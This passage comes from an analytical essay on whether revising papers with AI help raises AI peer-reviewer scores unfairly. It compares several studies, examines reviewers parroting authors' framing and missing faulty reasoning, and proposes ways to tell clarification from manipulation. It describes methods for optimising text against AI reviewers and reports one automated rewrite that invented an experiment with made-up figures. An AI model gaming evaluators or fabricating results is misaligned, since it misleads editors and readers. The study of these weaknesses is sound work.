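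The definitions also differ in the share of papers that would meet them by chance. For Hatzel and colleagues, that share is 27%, based on their control. Li and colleagues gave each paper three chances to pass a test at the 5% level, so up to 15% of papers could have passed even if no rewrite had any effect. They also report that more than 60% of papers had a higher average score under at least one strategy, but this is little evidence that the rewrites helped. If the rewrites did nothing and averages never tied, the original would score highest of the four versions only a quarter of the time, so 75% of papers would appear to improve. Chance matters much less for a one-point threshold with the reviewers that Yang and colleagues used, whose repeated scores for the same paper typically varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

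The average gains are also hard to compare directly, because Baumann and colleagues and Yang and colleagues averaged over all their papers, including those that didn't improve, while Li and colleagues averaged over only the successes. If 38% of papers gained 1.31 points and the rest gained nothing, the average over all papers would be 0.50, which is close to what a single rewrite of the main text achieved. With GPT 5.4 Mini's gain of 0.88, the average would be 0.33.

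Finally, the papers differed in how much room they had to improve. Two-thirds of Hatzel and colleagues' papers had been accepted by a major conference, whereas Li and colleagues chose rejected papers for their main test. Yang and colleagues screened out preprints with fatal flaws and those that AI reviewers scored very low or very high. Their 75.1% figure comes from middling papers and may not hold for all conference submissions.

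Yang and colleagues provide the only like-for-like comparison. They ran several methods on the same subset of papers, with the same two Claude reviewers and the same one-point threshold. They don't report how many papers were in the subset, but their percentages are consistent with 60.

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite, following Baumann and colleagues | +0.33 (30.0% gained a point) | +0.25 (28.3%) |
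| Repeated revision of the abstract only | +0.46 (36.7%) | +0.27 (30.0%) |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper with a fixed set of edits | +0.90 (53.3%) | +0.55 (41.7%) |
| Yang and colleagues' full system | +1.53 (86.7%) | +1.02 (73.3%) |

On equal terms, repeatedly revising the whole presentation gained four to five times as much as a single rewrite. Researchers have an incentive to make their own method look good, and Li and colleagues gave Masahiro Kaneko's abstract-only method far fewer attempts than Kaneko originally did. The gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

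The third row seems most relevant to ordinary authors. That method used as many rounds and reviews as the full system, but it wasn't explicitly aimed at exploiting the reviewer, and its edits weren't chosen to suit the reviewer's complaints. It still achieved more than half of the full system's gain. Authors could probably get much of the benefit just by revising repeatedly with an AI reviewer's comments in front of them, which many would regard as good practice.

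### Reviewers the author has not seen

An author may not know which model a venue will use or what instructions the model will receive, so gains from revising matter more if they carry over to other reviewers. Most of the evidence suggests that they do, though they become smaller.

Li and colleagues tested abstracts optimised against one reviewer on larger models from the same company, on models from the other company, and with simpler and more detailed reviewing instructions. Fewer papers improved significantly, but those that did gained about as much as before. The size of the gain depended on the model doing the final review. Abstracts optimised against GPT 5.4 Mini gained more when a Gemini model reviewed them, and the reverse also held. Li and colleagues regard these results as roughly a lower bound because they did not try to find abstracts that would score well with several reviewers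 at once.

Yang and colleagues found that revised papers gained an average of 1.42 points when reviewed by the model they were optimised for and 0.88 points, about 60% as much, when reviewed by one of the other two. Gains from the other models varied widely. Papers revised for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.93 points from Claude Sonnet 4, more than the 1.20 they gained from the intended reviewer, while papers revised for GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some reviewers may raise their scores more readily than others, whichever model a paper was revised for.

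The sample behind these figures was probably tiny. The paper doesn't state the sample size, but every gain it reports for transfer is a rounded multiple of one-fifteenth, which would fit five papers with three reviews each. Li and colleagues' larger test found an effect in the same direction, but the 60% figure could easily be far from the true value.

Scores also rose when the reviewer used other conferences' guidelines. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed papers that Yang and colleagues had optimised under ICLR's guidelines, scores rose by 0.60 under the NeurIPS guidelines and 0.53 under ICML's. Both use six-point scales, so the rises are 12% and 11% of the available range, compared with 13% for the original 1.20-point rise on ICLR's scale. These results come from the same small sample.

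Baumann and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although they didn't test transfer in the same way. Both of their rewriting models were from OpenAI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a reviewer, still raised more scores than it lowered. Its gains tended to be smaller than those from the GPT reviewers, and Baumann and colleagues think the difference partly reflects language models' known tendency to favour their own output. Hatzel and colleagues didn't test other AI reviewers or human ones.

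All four studies used fairly simple reviewers, in which one model reads the paper and fills in a form. A change of framing might affect AAAI's multi-stage system less, or the system might pass that framing from one stage to the next. None of the studies tested this, which is perhaps the most important gap in the evidence for venues building similar systems.

### The cost of revising

According to Li and colleagues, optimising the abstract of a conference paper of around 7,500 words costs about one dollar and takes about five minutes. Baumann and colleagues spent about 25 cents on a single rewrite of the main text. These prices depend on the model and will change, but they are negligible compared with the cost of running another experiment.

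Spending more may help. Li and colleagues chose one paper whose score hadn't risen significantly with Gemini 3 Flash and gave it about 17 times the usual budget. Its rating rose by about one more point, after rising half a point on the normal budget. They worry that this would favour authors with more computing resources. One paper is weak evidence, though, and if the standard budget is a dollar, most research groups could afford the $17 or so for the larger one. Whether authors are willing to do this, or have heard that it works, seems likely to matter more than how much money they have. In the numerical model above, this kind of uneven optimisation damaged the ranking most.

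### Low-scoring papers and missing experiments

Papers that start with low scores tend to gain the most. In Li and colleagues' tests, more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer originally rated below 4 improved significantly under at least one strategy, and those that did gained an average of at least 1.25 points. Of the papers rated between 4 and 7, fewer than 30% improved significantly, and the gain was about 0.75 points.

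Part of this difference may come from the scoring scale. The ICLR form that Li and colleagues used describes ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so moving up one level adds two points to a paper rated 3 but only one to a paper rated 5. The same shift in a reviewer's opinion therefore looks larger for a weak paper.

Hatzel and colleagues found a similar pattern on a scale with even steps. After cosmetic editing, scores rose for 42% of the papers rejected after human review and 33% of the accepted ones. Without editing, scores rose for 26% and 28% respectively, so random variation between reviews doesn't explain why the rejected papers gained more often. Uneven steps in the scale therefore can't fully explain the pattern. Weaker papers may also have more bad writing to fix.

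This pattern matters most where an AI score decides whether a person reads the paper, as it did at Agents4Science. These experiments suggest that scores are easier to raise for papers well below the cut-off than for borderline papers, which would often reach a human reviewer anyway.

Better presentation can raise scores only so far, however. Yang and colleagues report that when a paper's weaknesses came from real gaps in its experiments, such as testing on a single dataset, scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, with most of the improvement in the first few rounds. On ICLR's scale, 5 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 means marginally above it, so these papers tended to end up just below a favourable recommendation. The gaps evidently still affected the reviewers' scores to some extent.

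The plateau is only a tendency. One of Yang and colleagues' examples tested five methods on two datasets, much like the sensor paper, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially criticised it for using so few. The paper's rating still rose from 3 to 6 with no new experiments. Yang and colleagues don't say how many papers stalled at the plateau and how many got past it.

If the plateau is real and papers with better experiments level off higher, scores could still reflect the quality of the experiments after every author had revised until the gains ran out. They might even reflect it better than when some authors revise heavily and others don't. The four studies measured how far scores rose, but none checked whether the revised papers' scores still ranked the better research higher.

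## Why framing changes the scientific judgement

Framing could affect what an AI reviewer praises, what it criticises or how it weighs the two. The best evidence about which of these it affects comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared both the text and the scores of AI reviews from before and after revision.

### Repeating the paper's claims

Their most detailed example is the two-dataset paper, which proposed a way to measure how much of a dataset's structure a method preserves when it compresses the data into fewer dimensions. The paper's rating rose from 3 to 6 with no new experiments, and its scores for soundness, presentation and contribution each rose from 2 to 3 on a four-point scale.

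The first review said that the paper "addresses a genuine gap". The revised manuscript claimed to be the first work of its kind, and the second review listed this as a strength and called the gap "fundamental". The revised manuscript also described its two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The second review used the same phrase and praised the experiments as comprehensive.

Yang and colleagues call this parroting. The shared wording is good evidence of where the reviewer got its phrases, but weaker evidence that it checked nothing. Human reviewers borrow authors' phrases too. The error is that the judgement became more favourable when the facts behind it hadn't changed. Whether a measure is the first of its kind depends on earlier research, and describing two datasets differently doesn't change what they cover. A reviewer making this error with the sensor paper would list "works across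 domains" as a strength because the authors claim it in the introduction.

The reviewer seems to have taken some of its criticism from the paper as well. The second review raised two new weaknesses, and both matched limitations already stated in the revised paper.

### Treating an explained limitation as resolved

The first review listed six weaknesses. The second omitted three of them and stated the other three more mildly. For example, the reviewer had objected that the paper didn't compare its measure with others from information theory. The revised version didn't add any of these comparisons, but it explained why one of them would be impractical. The second review raised the omission again, but less severely, and acknowledged the explanation.

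The reviewer had also complained that the theory wasn't rigorous. After the revised version restated a known mathematical bound as a formal proposition with a proof, the reviewer complained instead that the theory lacked depth. The reviewer still objected, more mildly, to the use of only two datasets, but now also listed those datasets among the paper's strengths.

Yang and colleagues say that the revision resolved none of the six weaknesses, which seems too strict. One complaint was that the paper didn't analyse computational cost. The revised discussion added an analysis, and the complaint disappeared, which is reasonable if the analysis was correct. Some of the rise from 3 to 6 may therefore have been deserved, but that wouldn't explain why the two datasets became a strength.

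A similar doubt applies to the wider experiment. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and based on their ratings, 20 pairs had the same scientific content. On a scale where 2 means unchanged, the experimental setup averaged 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims averaged only 0.97. The revisions seldom changed the experiments but often changed the conclusions drawn from them, and a careful reviewer might well have penalised those changes.

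### Letting praise outweigh criticism

To see how common these changes were, Yang and colleagues had a language model compare the reviews from each round of revision with the reviews of the original paper. The model rated the praise as stronger in 86.1% of rounds and the criticism as harsher in 31.6%. The table combines the two results, and its bottom row is calculated from the other published figures.

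| | Criticism became milder | Criticism became harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Praise became stronger | 67.7% | 18.4% |
| Praise did not become stronger | 0.7% | 13.2% |

Praise and criticism usually moved in opposite directions. When praise did not increase, criticism nearly always got harsher. But in 18.4% of rounds, the reviews became both more complimentary and more critical.

In 15.8% of the rounds that raised the overall score, the criticism was also harsher than in the original reviews. A reviewer could reasonably raise the score while describing an old flaw more clearly if the authors had added a valuable experiment. But these rounds added no experiments, so the new praise seems to have outweighed the criticism without good reason. Because criticism didn't get harsher in most of the rounds that raised the score, softened criticism probably accounts for more of the gains than praise that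 outweighs harsher criticism.

These percentages depend on the model that compared the reviews. Yang and colleagues tested it on pairs of human reviews that rated the same paper at least three points apart. It correctly identified the direction of the difference in 93–96% of pairs for criticism and 85–91% for praise. Revisions often produce smaller differences, which are presumably harder to judge, so some of the 15.8% may be mistakes. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three reviewers in the experiment, although the paper describes it as separate from them.

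Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are easier to impress than to convince. This may be partly because the researchers instructed their system to protect any strengths that reviewers had already recognised, which by itself made praise less likely to fall.

### Higher scores for soundness

Li and colleagues found that when a rewritten abstract significantly raised a paper's overall rating, the scores for soundness and contribution consistently rose more than the score for presentation. This is some of the clearest evidence that framing affects the scientific judgement, because the presentation score should have risen the most if reviewers were only rewarding better writing.

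They also measured fluency by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Abstracts that a model had written from a summary of the paper were slightly less predictable than the originals, and the other two kinds of rewrite made no obvious difference. This counts against smoother prose as the explanation but doesn't rule out clearer prose, since a precise abstract can be easier to understand and harder to predict.

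The three scores may not be separate judgements, however. The model gives them in the same response as the overall rating, and a generally favourable impression could raise all of them. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a change in the overall score shows up mainly in contribution for some reviewer models and mainly in soundness for others.

Rewriting can also make the higher scores look more trustworthy. Under two of the three strategies Li and colleagues tried, a paper's eight ratings agreed more closely after a successful rewrite. An editor who ran the AI reviewer several times might take this agreement as a sign of confidence.

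### Framing and quality in the training data

One possible cause is the correlation between framing and merit described earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues likewise note that stronger papers are often more polished and confident, and a model trained on papers and reviews could learn to treat confident framing as a sign of merit.

This is plausible but still conjecture, because none of the experiments described here changed the training data. A direct test would be to train two otherwise similar models, one on data in which framing correlates with quality and one on data in which it doesn't, and compare how sensitive they are to presentation.

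*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a related cause. More than 85% of published results are positive, so a model trained on the literature may be poor at recognising failed research. The paper suggests that training on structured records of failure would help reviewers spot methodological errors, but says this is untested.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models can judge papers largely from the authors' own summaries. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) used a language model to compare papers in pairs and help rank them. In the most favourable setting, the correlation with human judgements was about 0.70 when the model read full papers and 0.66 when it read only abstracts. Earlier work cited in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) found that scores based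 on titles and abstracts were about as accurate as those based on full texts, or more accurate.

Rewriting the abstract can change the score, which isn't surprising if a reviewer can get most of its accuracy from the abstract. But these studies don't show that the models rely on tone, because abstracts report results as well as promoting them.

### Preference for a model's own writing

Another possible cause is self-preference, which Baumann and colleagues suspected in their results. Yang and colleagues found larger gains from the model that a paper was revised for, which they also regard as consistent with self-preference. However, their experiment can't isolate it, because the same model wrote the revision and supplied the reviews that guided it. The extra gain could come from edits that addressed that model's particular criticisms.

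In a cleaner comparison by Li, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, changing one aspect of presentation at a time in opposite directions, such as more assertive or more cautious. Neither model used reviewers' comments to guide its rewrites, which five models then reviewed. If GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own writing, it should have scored its own rewrites higher than Claude's in both directions. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.5 raised its scores by about 0.05 points for its own rewrites and 0.08 for Claude's, when the published figures for the two directions are averaged.

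A general preference for AI-written text doesn't appear to explain much either. Across all reviewers and both sets of reviewing instructions, positive rewrites raised scores by an average of 0.16 points and negative rewrites lowered them by 0.14. These changes nearly cancel out, as one would expect if the framing mattered more than whether a model had rewritten the paper. But they could also cancel out if a preference for AI text were partly offsetting a larger penalty for unfavourable framing, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

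Results comparing human-written and AI-written papers are also mixed. Li and colleagues found that two of their three strategies succeeded more often on human-written papers. They suggest that AI-written papers may already be closer to what the reviewer prefers. But exaggerating the contribution succeeded more often on AI-written papers that started with low ratings. The two groups also came from different conferences, ICLR and Agents4Science, so authorship wasn't the only difference. Self-preference may well contribute to the gains, but there is little evidence it is the main cause.

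### Confidence and length

An experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues gives more direct evidence that AI reviewers favour confident framing. Presenting a paper's claims and novelty more assertively raised the overall score by an average of 0.19 points, and presenting them more cautiously lowered it by 0.35. Modest wording may therefore hurt authors more than confident wording helps them. The size of the effect varied between reviewers, and some kinds of rewrite raised scores from some reviewers and lowered them from others.

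Sophisticated language alone made almost no difference. More complex vocabulary and sentences changed the average score by 0.02 points, and simpler ones changed it by 0.01. Leniency doesn't seem to explain the reviewers' sensitivity to rewriting either. Stricter reviewing instructions lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently reduce that sensitivity.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the automatic checks covered only structural items such as citations, equations and code. The rewriting models had instructions to preserve the scientific meaning, but some rewrites may still have changed what a paper claimed, in which case a change in score could be appropriate.

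The evidence that length raises scores is weaker. Li, Wang and colleagues cite studies in which AI judges of other kinds of text preferred longer answers, but none of the experiments on revised papers varied length separately from framing. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) found that models generally scored health and life science articles higher when they read the full text than when they read only the title and abstract. It conjectures that models may not understand complex methods and may guess that a long description means good methods. But the full text also contains real evidence of quality, which could also explain the higher scores.

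### Missed errors in reasoning

A reviewer that can't tell whether the evidence supports a claim has to rely mostly on the claim itself. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) directly tested whether AI reviewers can make this judgement. They treat a paper as a chain in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the main findings. Overclaiming breaks the chain because the findings go further than the results.

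The researchers took 133 accepted papers in AI and language processing and used GPT-4o-mini to break one link in a paper's argument at a time. For example, it turned a correlation into a causal claim, added a result to a conclusion without any experiment to support it, or weakened a result that a conclusion relied on. This produced 391 faulty versions. For comparison, the researchers made 540 versions with harmless changes to spelling, grammar, layout or sentence structure. Human annotators checked a sample of the faulty versions and agreed that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness.

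Twelve AI reviewers then assessed the papers. For each reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych measured changes in the score, the share of positive comments and the number of comments about the research logic. The faulty reasoning had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures for any reviewer, compared with the harmless edits.

They also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the fault and lowered the score, and the test easily detected its reaction. The gap between faulty and harmless versions averaged 1.70 standard deviations for this reviewer and at most 0.13 for the real ones. The test could therefore have detected a real reviewer that reacted consistently, but it could have missed one that caught only a few faults, so "no significant effect" doesn't mean that the reviewers never noticed anything.

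The harmless edits changed the reviews a lot. Depending on the reviewer, about 27% to 57% of the points made in either review appeared in both. These figures are rough because a language model matched the points, and its accuracy was 78% in a human check. Still, the reviewers appear to have reacted to irrelevant details while being insensitive to important faults.

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones do better on some tests. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers, including wrong numbers, faulty equations, misquoted sources and contradictions between the abstract and the body. The table shows the share of these errors that three models caught, first with a one-sentence review request and then with detailed instructions.

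| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% |

The two studies don't contradict each other, because many of these errors are easier to locate than a gap between evidence and conclusion. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system mentioned the planted fault in 27% of 115 papers from the earlier dataset. That system used a model with 8 billion parameters, while one using a model with 397 billion parameters mentioned the fault in 21%. Frontier models might do better on these faults, but the results suggest that the problem persists.

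Omissions seem particularly difficult for AI reviewers to detect. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and individual systems caught between 30 and 71 of them. Every system missed the same seven, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper. This matters when a revision changes only the presentation, because rewording the rest of a paper doesn't supply a missing experiment.

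Detection rates for planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers do on real papers. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every review system performed worse on real mistakes than on contradictions inserted by a language model. A detected error also may not affect the verdict. Neither Zubeldia and colleagues nor Litvak measured whether catching an error lowered the score, and *ProReviewer* reports that some errors appeared in the system's working notes but not in its final review.

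It is therefore well established that AI reviewers often miss faulty reasoning, but how much this contributes to presentation sensitivity can still only be inferred. It can't be the whole explanation, because both of Claude Sonnet 4.5's reviews of the paper that rose from 3 to 6 mentioned that there were only two datasets, but the second review gave the problem less weight.

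## Telling manipulation from clearer writing

A revision may raise a paper's score by making the paper better. A paper should tell other researchers what its authors did and found, and one that buries its main result or skips a step does this badly. Li, Wang and colleagues accept that clarity legitimately matters; their concern is whether rewriting systematically changes judgements about merit. An AI reviewer that ignored the writing completely would be hard to game by rewriting, but would give authors no reason to write well.

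Clearer writing can even justify a higher score for soundness. Suppose the sensor paper doesn't say whether the researchers tuned their methods on the same readings they used to measure the error. If they did, the error figures are probably too low, so a careful reviewer would mark the paper down. Adding a sentence saying that they used separate readings would give the reviewer a good reason to trust the research more, even though the research itself hasn't changed. Li and colleagues' finding that soundness scores rose more than presentation scores is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove gaming.

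Similarly, Baumann and colleagues reminded their AI reviewer, in instructions adapted from Agents4Science, to reward authors for being open about limitations. A reviewer following those instructions should be somewhat gentler about a flaw that the authors admit.

Yang and colleagues accept that clarity can deserve credit, but argue that it can't explain everything they saw. Their best example is the paper whose two datasets became a strength after the authors called them "complementary data regimes". The phrase clarified nothing, because the reviewer already knew how many datasets there were.

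Other evidence also counts against readability as the main explanation. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, making the language simpler or more sophisticated barely changed the scores. Yang and colleagues' system kept the new version in 30.8% of all rounds, but in only 27.8% of the rounds that included local polishing of the text. Most rounds probably combined several kinds of edit, so these figures don't isolate the effect of polishing, but they don't suggest that smoother prose drove the gains.

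Readability is only one part of clarity, though. One of Li and colleagues' three strategies was to ask for a clearer, more precise abstract that claimed only what the paper supported. This also raised scores, and some of those abstracts may simply have been better.

### The same edit can inform or mislead

Yang and colleagues conclude that no clean line separates clarification from manipulation. A new account of earlier research can show fairly where a paper fits, or it can exaggerate the paper's novelty. The difference is whether the framing matches the science, which can't be judged from the wording alone.

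The phrase "across domains" is misleading in the sensor paper, which has two datasets. If the researchers had tested their method on twelve datasets from twelve fields and forgotten to say so in the introduction, adding the phrase would help readers. A good reviewer would give credit for it then, but little or none when there are only two datasets.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that emphasising a paper's reported comparisons more raised its overall score by 0.29 points on average, and emphasising them less lowered it by 0.30. This result is hard to interpret because more emphasis could help a reviewer find important evidence or distract the reviewer from weaker results elsewhere, and the average could include both effects. It would be more informative to know whether papers with stronger evidence gained more.

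Software for detecting "manipulative" wording is unlikely to work well, because even a perfect detector of confident language would flag authors whose confidence is justified.

### A definition based on expert judgement

Li and colleagues' "sensitivity mismatch", described earlier, gets round this by defining gaming in terms of expert judgement instead of wording. Let x be the original paper and x′ the revised one. V is the expert consensus score and f is the AI reviewer's score. A revision exploits the AI reviewer if

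|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε, while f(x′) is much higher than f(x).

Here ε is a tolerance that allows for noise in human reviewing.

This is a good starting point because it allows for real improvements, since a revision that makes the paper clearer should also raise V. But the definition gives odd results in some cases. The table applies it to three possible revisions of the sensor paper, using invented scores and a tolerance of 0.5 points. The last column shows a simple alternative, the change in the AI reviewer's score minus the change in the experts' score.

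| Revision | Change in expert score | Change in AI score | Gaming under the definition? | Unearned gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that tuning and testing used separate readings | +0.8 | +1.0 | No | 0.2 |
| Adds that the method works "across domains" | 0 | +1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Claims to have solved the problem of missing data | −1.0 | +1.0 | No | 2.0 |

The third revision is the worst, but it falls outside the definition because the experts noticed the exaggeration and lowered their scores. Li and colleagues define it this way because they assume that human experts will keep reviewing alongside AI, so an author wouldn't want to annoy them. Where an AI score alone decides whether a person reads the paper, the author risks much less by exaggerating.

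The choice of tolerance also matters, because a tolerance of one point would classify all three revisions as gaming, including the helpful one. Subtracting the experts' change avoids both problems, but it requires the two scales to be comparable, and raw scores often aren't. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

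A harder problem is that V is an ideal that nobody can observe directly. Li and colleagues changed only the abstract to keep merit fixed, which makes it plausible that V stayed about the same, but they didn't measure it. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which human reviewers assess both the original and edited versions of many papers. That would be the most direct test, but none of the five studies of revised papers appears to have run it.

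Such a study is feasible for a large set of papers but not for a single one. Suppose human scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each reviewer sees only one version. If the revisions made no difference to experts, a study would need around 150 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of showing that the average change was within half a point. Researchers could spread those reviews over 150 papers, but no editor could collect 300 reviews of one manuscript. The definition is therefore better for judging an AI reviewer than for accusing an author.

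Finally, experts can be swayed too. If "across domains" fooled the experts and the AI reviewer equally, both scores would rise and the problem wouldn't show up under either version of the definition. V therefore has to come from experts who have checked the claims against the evidence and know the earlier research, and ordinary review scores are only a rough substitute.

### Other explanations for a higher score

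An AI reviewer's score may rise after a revision because misleading framing swayed the reviewer, the revision made the paper clearer, the revision changed the scientific content, or the author selected a lucky review. These causes would produce different results if informed experts read both versions and the AI reviewer scored them again.

| Explanation | Informed experts' scores | AI score on fresh review |
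|---|---|---|
| Real clarification | Rise | Still higher |
| Altered content | Fall if the new content is false or unsupported | Usually still higher |
| Chance selection | Unchanged | Back to the original level |
| Sensitivity to misleading framing | Unchanged or fall | Still higher |

#### Altered content

Altered content is a serious problem for Baumann and colleagues' experiment. They inspected five randomly chosen papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section on an experiment that never happened, with invented accuracy figures. Another had a new theorem without a proof. A third had gained generic answers to hypothetical questions from reviewers.

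An AI reviewer that rewards an invented experiment has failed to detect fabrication, which is a different failure from overrating a paper because of its framing. Asking the reviewer to ignore promotional language wouldn't help, because invented results can appear in modest prose. Someone would have to check whether the experiment took place.

Hatzel and colleagues criticise the design for this reason. Baumann and colleagues describe their rewrites as cosmetic, but their instructions didn't enforce this and may have encouraged deeper changes. When Hatzel and colleagues used a similar prompt without the parts most likely to cause such changes, scores hardly rose overall (an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, which missed their threshold for significance). This suggests that added content may have contributed to the original gain of 0.45 points. The evidence isn't decisive, because the two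 studies used different papers and AI reviewers, and explicit permission to fabricate didn't raise scores much in Hatzel and colleagues' own tests.

Baumann and colleagues also counted words to show that the changes were mostly stylistic. The rewrites added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than they removed, and 45% more emphatic words, such as "robust". We can't tell from these counts whether the changes were misleading. More hedging might make a paper more accurate, and whether "robust" is fair depends on the results.

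Another of their answers to the claim that rewriting improves papers is that their procedure was fully automatic, while conferences hold authors responsible for everything in a submission. An author who unknowingly submitted the invented experiment would risk a misconduct case. This is a good reason not to submit an unchecked rewrite, but it doesn't apply to an author who reads every change and keeps only the accurate ones.

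The other studies controlled content more carefully, though not perfectly. Yang and colleagues let their system reword the analysis of results only if the facts stayed the same, but rewording can still shift the meaning. Li, Wang and colleagues' automatic checks could also have missed such shifts. Revising only the abstract has the advantage of leaving the body of the paper unchanged. The abstract can still misdescribe the body, but a reviewer with the full text could notice.

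#### Chance selection

An author who asks for many reviews and keeps the version with the best one will see an apparent gain even if every version is equally good. Yang and colleagues report that scores from the same AI reviewer for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28 points. Take 0.2 as a typical value, and suppose that an author writes 32 equally good versions and gets one review of each. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of 32 scores is expected to be about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best version would therefore look

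2.07 × 0.2 ≈ 0.41 points

better than the original. None of this gain is real, and on a fresh review the expected score would return to where it started.

In practice, the AI reviewer would probably give some versions slightly higher scores on average. If those real differences also had a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of 32 versions would look about 0.59 points better, and half of that gain would remain in a fresh review. Even that half might not reflect clearer writing, because it only shows that the AI reviewer consistently scores the version higher.

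Yang and colleagues' average gain of 1.21 points is too large to be explained by selecting versions that scored well by chance. They compared the original with at most eight revisions. With a single review per version and no fresh review, the highest-scoring of nine equally good versions would look only about 0.3 points better than the original if repeated scores of the same version had a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 0.4 points better if it were 0.28. They used three reviews per version, which should have reduced the noise further.

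Selection also can't explain the small effect of cosmetic editing in Hatzel and colleagues' study, because they didn't keep the highest-scoring version. Their editing model was supposed to make only superficial changes, so the most likely explanations are that the edits made the papers clearer or that the scores are sensitive to framing, and they don't claim to know which. Some of the edits reorganised the text substantially, which could have made the papers better.

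Noise is a bigger problem with less stable reviewers. When Hatzel and colleagues ran four open-weight models three times on each paper, the three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers. For 22.1%, the highest and lowest scores differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale. An author who revises a paper and scores it again with one of these models could easily mistake random variation for improvement.

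A related effect is regression to the mean. A paper with an unusually low score has often had bad luck, so its next score tends to be higher even without changes. Li, Wang and colleagues found that low initial scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall, which is what this effect would produce. But they rewrote each paper in two opposite directions. Regression to the mean affects both versions equally, so it can't explain the difference between their scores.

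### How human readers respond to framing

Human readers also respond to framing, so a fair comparison with AI reviewers has to take that into account. In medicine, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Boutron, Altman and colleagues tested its effect on readers in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014). They chose trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an abstract with spin or a version rewritten without it.

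Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small. These clinicians were also more interested in reading the full article, but they rated the trial's rigour 0.59 points lower. By contrast, the rewritten abstracts in Li and colleagues' study raised AI reviewers' scores for soundness.

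A later trial suggests that clear reporting can protect readers from overstatement. In *Influence of Overstated Abstract Conclusions on Clinicians* (2017), Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care physicians to read abstracts with or without overstated conclusions, all of which clearly reported the main result. The overstatement made almost no difference to how beneficial physicians thought the treatment was (0.07 points), and those who read the overstated conclusions considered them less valid.

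These trials don't show how human peer reviewers would behave, because the clinicians read only abstracts and mainly judged treatments, while reviewers read whole papers and judge research. But the second trial suggests that people can resist framing when they have the relevant evidence. AI reviewers in the experiments on revised papers also had the evidence, yet they still gave the revised versions higher scores.

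Promotional language was spreading long before AI reviewers existed. *Use of Positive and Negative Words in Scientific PubMed Abstracts between 1974 and 2014* (Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte, 2015) found that the frequency of positive words such as "novel" and "robust" rose from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014. Authors apparently thought such words were worth using, though the increase doesn't prove that reviewers rewarded them.

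There is some evidence that they were right, at least for grants. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, studied tens of thousands of funded and unfunded proposals. Proposals with more promotional language were up to twice as likely to be funded. They also tended to be more innovative and, if funded, to produce more highly cited papers. Promotional language may therefore have carried information about merit, as natural framing does in the earlier numerical model. If so, reviewers who gave it some weight weren't necessarily making a mistake, but they would be if everyone learned to write that way.

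### Disagreement between human reviewers

Human judgement is also a difficult standard to use because reviewers disagree so much. Across 112,180 pairs of ICLR 2026 reviews, Baumann and colleagues found that two reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.18. Some of this disagreement comes from reviewers using the scale differently. Hatzel and colleagues cite an analysis of another conference in which the correlation was 0.55 after correcting for these differences.

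When individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.18, averaging more of them improves reliability slowly. If reviewers' errors are independent, the average scores of two separate panels of four would correlate at about 0.47, and each panel would need about 18 people for the correlation to reach 0.8. A typical set of reviews is therefore a poor measure of the expert consensus that Li and colleagues' definition requires.

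AI and human scores correlated weakly, at 0.15, in Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 papers. Human reviewers' scores for those papers correlated with each other at only 0.14, so even a score that captured the human consensus perfectly would correlate with a single reviewer's scores at about 0.37, the square root of 0.14. The AI scores do poorly by that standard, although they seem to agree with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agree with each other. With 60 papers, all these figures are uncertain.

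### Predicting acceptance

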